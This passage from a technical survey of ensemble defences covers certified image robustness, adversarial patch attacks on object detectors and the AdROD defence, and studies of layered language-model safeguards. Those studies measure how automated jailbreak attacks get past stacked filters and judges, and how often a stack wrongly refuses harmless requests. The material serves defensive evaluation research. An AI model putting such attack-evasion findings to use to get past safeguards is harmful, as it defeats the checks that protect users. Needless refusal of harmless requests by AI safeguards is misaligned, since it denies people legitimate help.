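| DRT | Any attack | L2, 0.5 | 57.8 | 60.2 |
| DRT | Any attack | L2, 1.5 | 24.2 | 30.3 |
| DRT | Any attack | L2, 1.75 | 19.6 | 24.1 |

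The two norms can be compared in one direction. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255 changes the image by at most 1.74 in L2 norm, so a certificate of radius 1.75 covers every attack within the usual per-pixel budget. DRT's 24.1% at that radius is therefore a guarantee at 8/255, apart from the small sampling error in each certificate. That is more than double the 10.7% that eight DVERGE members kept under white-box attack at 0.03, and a stronger attack could only lower DVERGE's figure.

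The guarantee reduces accuracy and requires a lot of computation. The DRT ensemble that provides it has 56.1% certified accuracy at radius 0, while the three-member DVERGE ensemble classifies 91.3% of clean images correctly. Certifying one image takes 300,000 network evaluations, because each of the three networks must classify 100,000 noisy copies. Adversarially trained ensembles keep roughly 50% accuracy under the strongest attacks tried at about the same budget, but there is no proof that a better attack won't lower it.

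DRT adds 4.5 points of certified accuracy at this radius. The plain ensemble's true robust accuracy could be well above its certified 19.6%, so the true gap between the two ensembles could be larger or smaller.

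## Diverse ensembles of object detectors and language-model safeguards

All the ensembles discussed so far return one class label per image. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and a language-model safeguard determines whether to allow a request or response. These outputs need different aggregation rules, which change what an attacker has to do to succeed.

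### Combining boxes instead of labels

Attacks on detectors often use a patch, a printed pattern placed on or near an object to hide it from the detector. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch freely but can't change the rest of the image, so the budget ε has no direct counterpart. Attackers also optimize over several models at once. For example, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) optimizes one patch on a weighted sum of several detectors' losses, because patches made on a single detector usually transfer poorly.

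To combine detectors, a system first matches boxes that overlap enough to count as the same object. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) then discards any object that only one detector found, since these are generally false positives. But under attack, the discarded box may be the only correct one.

Affirmative fusion instead keeps every box that any member finds. To hide an object, the attacker then has to suppress it in every member, not just a majority. With the three perpendicular linear members from earlier, that raises the required distance from 1.41m to 1.73m. But every member's false positives also survive, and an attacker who wants to plant a fake object needs to fool only one member.

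### How AdROD varies its detectors

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects a car's camera with an ensemble that changes on every video frame. (This Wu is not the lead author of the 2023 theorem on ensemble vulnerability.) A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, generates a new detector from each new sample of random noise, so an attacker can't know in advance which detectors will process a frame.

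A standard hypernetwork needs 67 to 88 times as many parameters as the detector it generates. AdROD keeps a trained base detector and generates only small corrections to it. For a layer with a b-by-a weight matrix Θ, the hypernetwork produces a matrix B with r columns and a matrix A with r rows, and the new weights are

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA.$$

With r = 4 and a small version of YOLO, a fast and widely used detector, this reduces the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

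The detectors differ in two ways. One is in their weights, because training penalizes correlation between different detectors' weights at each layer. Weight diversity is only loosely related to how differently the detectors behave. For example, reordering a network's hidden units and adjusting the next layer to match makes the weights look quite different, but the network still computes the same function.

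Wu and colleagues create what they call functional diversity by scrambling the input image. The noise that generates a detector also sets an order for shuffling the pixels within each 4-by-4 block, and each detector is trained on images shuffled in its own order. A patch therefore reaches every detector in a different form. Training uses only clean images.

The table shows their ablation with ten detectors and affirmative fusion. The attacker used the undefended detector to make a stop-sign patch. Attack success is the share of frames in which the system misses the sign, misclassifies it or places its box badly. Clean precision is mAP50, a standard detection score from 0 to 1.

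| Variant | Attack success | Clean precision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of diversity | 0.705 | 0.562 |
| Weight diversity only | 0.613 | 0.544 |
| Functional diversity only | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| Both | 0.195 | 0.424 |

Used separately, the two kinds lowered attack success by 0.09 and 0.21, but together they lowered it by 0.51. Shuffling the input of an ordinary detector without retraining it worsened the results, with attack success of 0.834 and precision of 0.132.

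A combined figure like 0.195 does not show that the individual detectors resist the patch, because affirmative fusion can produce it from detectors that the patch usually fools. If ten detectors each missed the sign 85% of the time, independently, all ten would miss it only about 20% of the time.

### Recovering clean precision

Affirmative fusion lowers clean precision by 0.138 here, so the main version of the system, AdROD-I, is more selective. Wu and colleagues noticed that the detectors disagree more about an attacked object than about a typical false positive. AdROD-I keeps confident boxes and also low-confidence boxes at the ten positions where the detectors' scores vary most. It then merges these with the base detector's boxes on the unshuffled image. Precision recovers to 0.541, and attack success stays at 0.195.

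AdROD-I takes about 13 times as long as one detector, which limits it to 5.4 frames per second on the car computer used for testing. AdROD-II runs the base detector alone until a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames, then starts the ensemble. In an outdoor test with a printed patch, average attack success was 0.025 for AdROD-I and 0.058 for AdROD-II. Results were less favorable in a third-party vehicle test, where one patch succeeded on 76% of frames against the undefended detector and on 31% and 35% against the two versions.

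Adversarial training on stop-sign patches did about as well on the stop-sign patch from the ablation (0.190) and slightly better on three others. But it generalized poorly to two patches that hide people, where attack success was 0.676 and 0.646, compared with 0.172 and 0.088 for AdROD-I.

### Whether the attacker optimized against the fused output

Wu and colleagues' adaptive attacker averages the hiding loss over the base detector and either two or ten sampled detectors, using their outputs before any filtering or fusion. Only the finished patch goes through the whole system. The attacker may know the hypernetwork and how it samples noise, but not the noise used on a given frame.

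The highest attack success was 0.257, with two sampled detectors. With ten sampled detectors and every component disclosed, it was 0.169, lower than the 0.195 from the patch made without any knowledge of the defense. This is the same warning sign as an image classifier having higher accuracy under white-box attacks than under transfer attacks.

The ten-detector patch was also weak against the undefended detector, where success fell from 0.728 to 0.234 even though that detector was part of the average. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of hiding an object from many detectors at once with one patch. That may be right, but stopping the optimization too early could also explain the drop.

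The average is also a poor match for a system that can recover an object from one member's box, because it can improve while the member that best detects the object hardly changes. A second adaptive attack was designed to reduce the disagreement between members that AdROD-I uses as a signal, but it succeeded less often than the first. The 0.257 is therefore a lower limit on what an informed attacker can achieve.

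Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven other patch defenses in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* and found that adaptive attacks can get past many of them. Some complex or random defenses held up better. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing an attack through them. Gradient masking causes the same difficulty, so the difficulty isn't evidence that no effective patch exists.

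### When two safeguards fail on the same input

Developers often protect a language model with several safeguards, such as a filter on incoming prompts and a separate model that classifies requests and responses. If any safeguard can block a request, a harmful request must get past all of them, much as a patch must hide an object from every detector under affirmative fusion. In the work described here, designers hope that different mechanisms will fail on different inputs, rather than training the safeguards to differ.

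Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, examine that hope. If two safeguards see the same prompts and fail on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them, both fail on a share

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each fails 20% of the time, both fail on 4% of prompts at ρ = 0 and on 12% at ρ = 0.5.

The formula requires both safeguards to fail on the same prompt, but evaluators often attack each safeguard separately, which produces a different prompt for each. Suppose an evaluator tests two safeguards, A and B, on ten harmful requests. For five requests, the evaluator finds one prompt that gets past A and another that gets past B. For the other five, the evaluator finds no prompt that gets past either. Each safeguard blocks every prompt written against the other.

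| What the evaluator counts | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Neither fails | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests, each safeguard attacked separately | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | +1 |
| 20 prompts, each shown to both safeguards | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | −0.33 |

A and B together block all twenty prompts, as the second row shows, even though they look redundant in the first. Both correlations are correct because the first row compares which requests are vulnerable, while the second compares which prompts get through. We can't tell from either correlation whether an attacker who targets both safeguards at once would find a prompt that both admit.

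Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore define three quantities:

- Behavior-level co-vulnerability is whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker targets each one separately.
- Prompt-level co-failure is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt. The formula applies to this one.
- The assembled-stack residual is how often attacks on the complete system succeed.

### What the safeguard measurements found

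Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on seven safeguards around two open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They ran two kinds of automated attack, three times each. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for Vicuna-7B, the more weakly protected model, and the first kind of attack.

As a baseline, two independent runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards succeeded on similar requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. The safeguards' pairwise correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. The largest was only 0.026 above the baseline, less than the 0.094 spread among the three baseline estimates. The safeguards do fail together, but these data don't show that similarities between their mechanisms are the cause.

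Much of the correlation comes from some requests being easier to attack than others, like the easy and hard images in the earlier calculation. After adjusting for how often each request succeeded with no safeguards, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. On the other model, Llama-2, attacks succeeded too rarely to give a stable baseline.

The prompt-level measure used the same 800 attack prompts for every safeguard. Two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked anything. Four of the seven safeguards left the model's response unchanged on at least 770 prompts. Scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts is therefore important, because otherwise two inactive safeguards look like two that share a weakness. A high block rate can also mislead. On Llama-2, one safeguard blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those attacks would have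 failed without it.

When the safeguards were attacked as one system without the guard model, the remaining six let through 57.3% of attacks, compared with 64.7% for the best one alone. The combined rate was higher than the 47.3% predicted by counting the requests on which all six had failed separately.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this gap to interactions between safeguards, but randomness in the search could explain much of it. Without safeguards, their attack succeeds on about 74% of requests. Given the 0.620 correlation between runs, two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. Requiring success in both runs therefore lowers the success rate by about 7 points even without safeguards, which is about the size of the gaps they found for pairs of safeguards (6.7 to 8.7 points).

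Interactions between the safeguards are much clearer on harmless requests, which involve no search. Of 100 such requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused.

The results also depend on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of the first kind of attack and 19% of the second, although the second tried only a thirtieth as many candidates. The automated grader gave inconsistent results on 4.7% of repeated judgments, which is far too little to explain that difference.

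### Fixed test cases without an attacker

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measures co-failure on shared inputs, without an attacker who adapts to the safeguards. The inputs are actions that an AI agent proposes to take on a computer, 560 of which should be blocked. The safeguards are a set of fixed rules and four language models acting as judges.

Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions missed 5.2% together, although independence would predict 1.1%. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of those judges together missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate:

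$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two judges are worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules plus a judge about 2.

Different mechanisms therefore seem to help on fixed cases. Yang doesn't claim that the rules and judges are independent, because there is too little data to establish it. Safeguards with low correlation can also still perform poorly. On one outside set of actions, the rules missed 52.9%, so they would miss about half of the actions that even a perfectly independent partner missed.

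### Which conclusions carry over from image classifiers

AdROD's ablation directly tests the conclusion that varied members can resist an attack made on a different model. The safeguard studies test whether members share failures because some inputs are harder than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed also show that testing the members separately can give misleading results for the whole ensemble, most clearly for refusals of harmless requests.

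Other conclusions extend to object detectors and language-model safeguards only by argument. In any kind of ensemble, a joint attack can succeed even if attacks transfer poorly between members, but none of these studies demonstrated a successful joint attack on members that resisted each other's attacks. The gradient geometry applies only loosely to detectors, because a patch can change pixels by large amounts, for which a linear approximation may be poor. Text has no small continuous perturbations, so the square-root rule for orthogonal members has no direct counterpart there.

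None of these studies trained detectors or safeguards with ADP, GAL, DVERGE or TRS, so the accuracies reported for those methods apply only to image classifiers.
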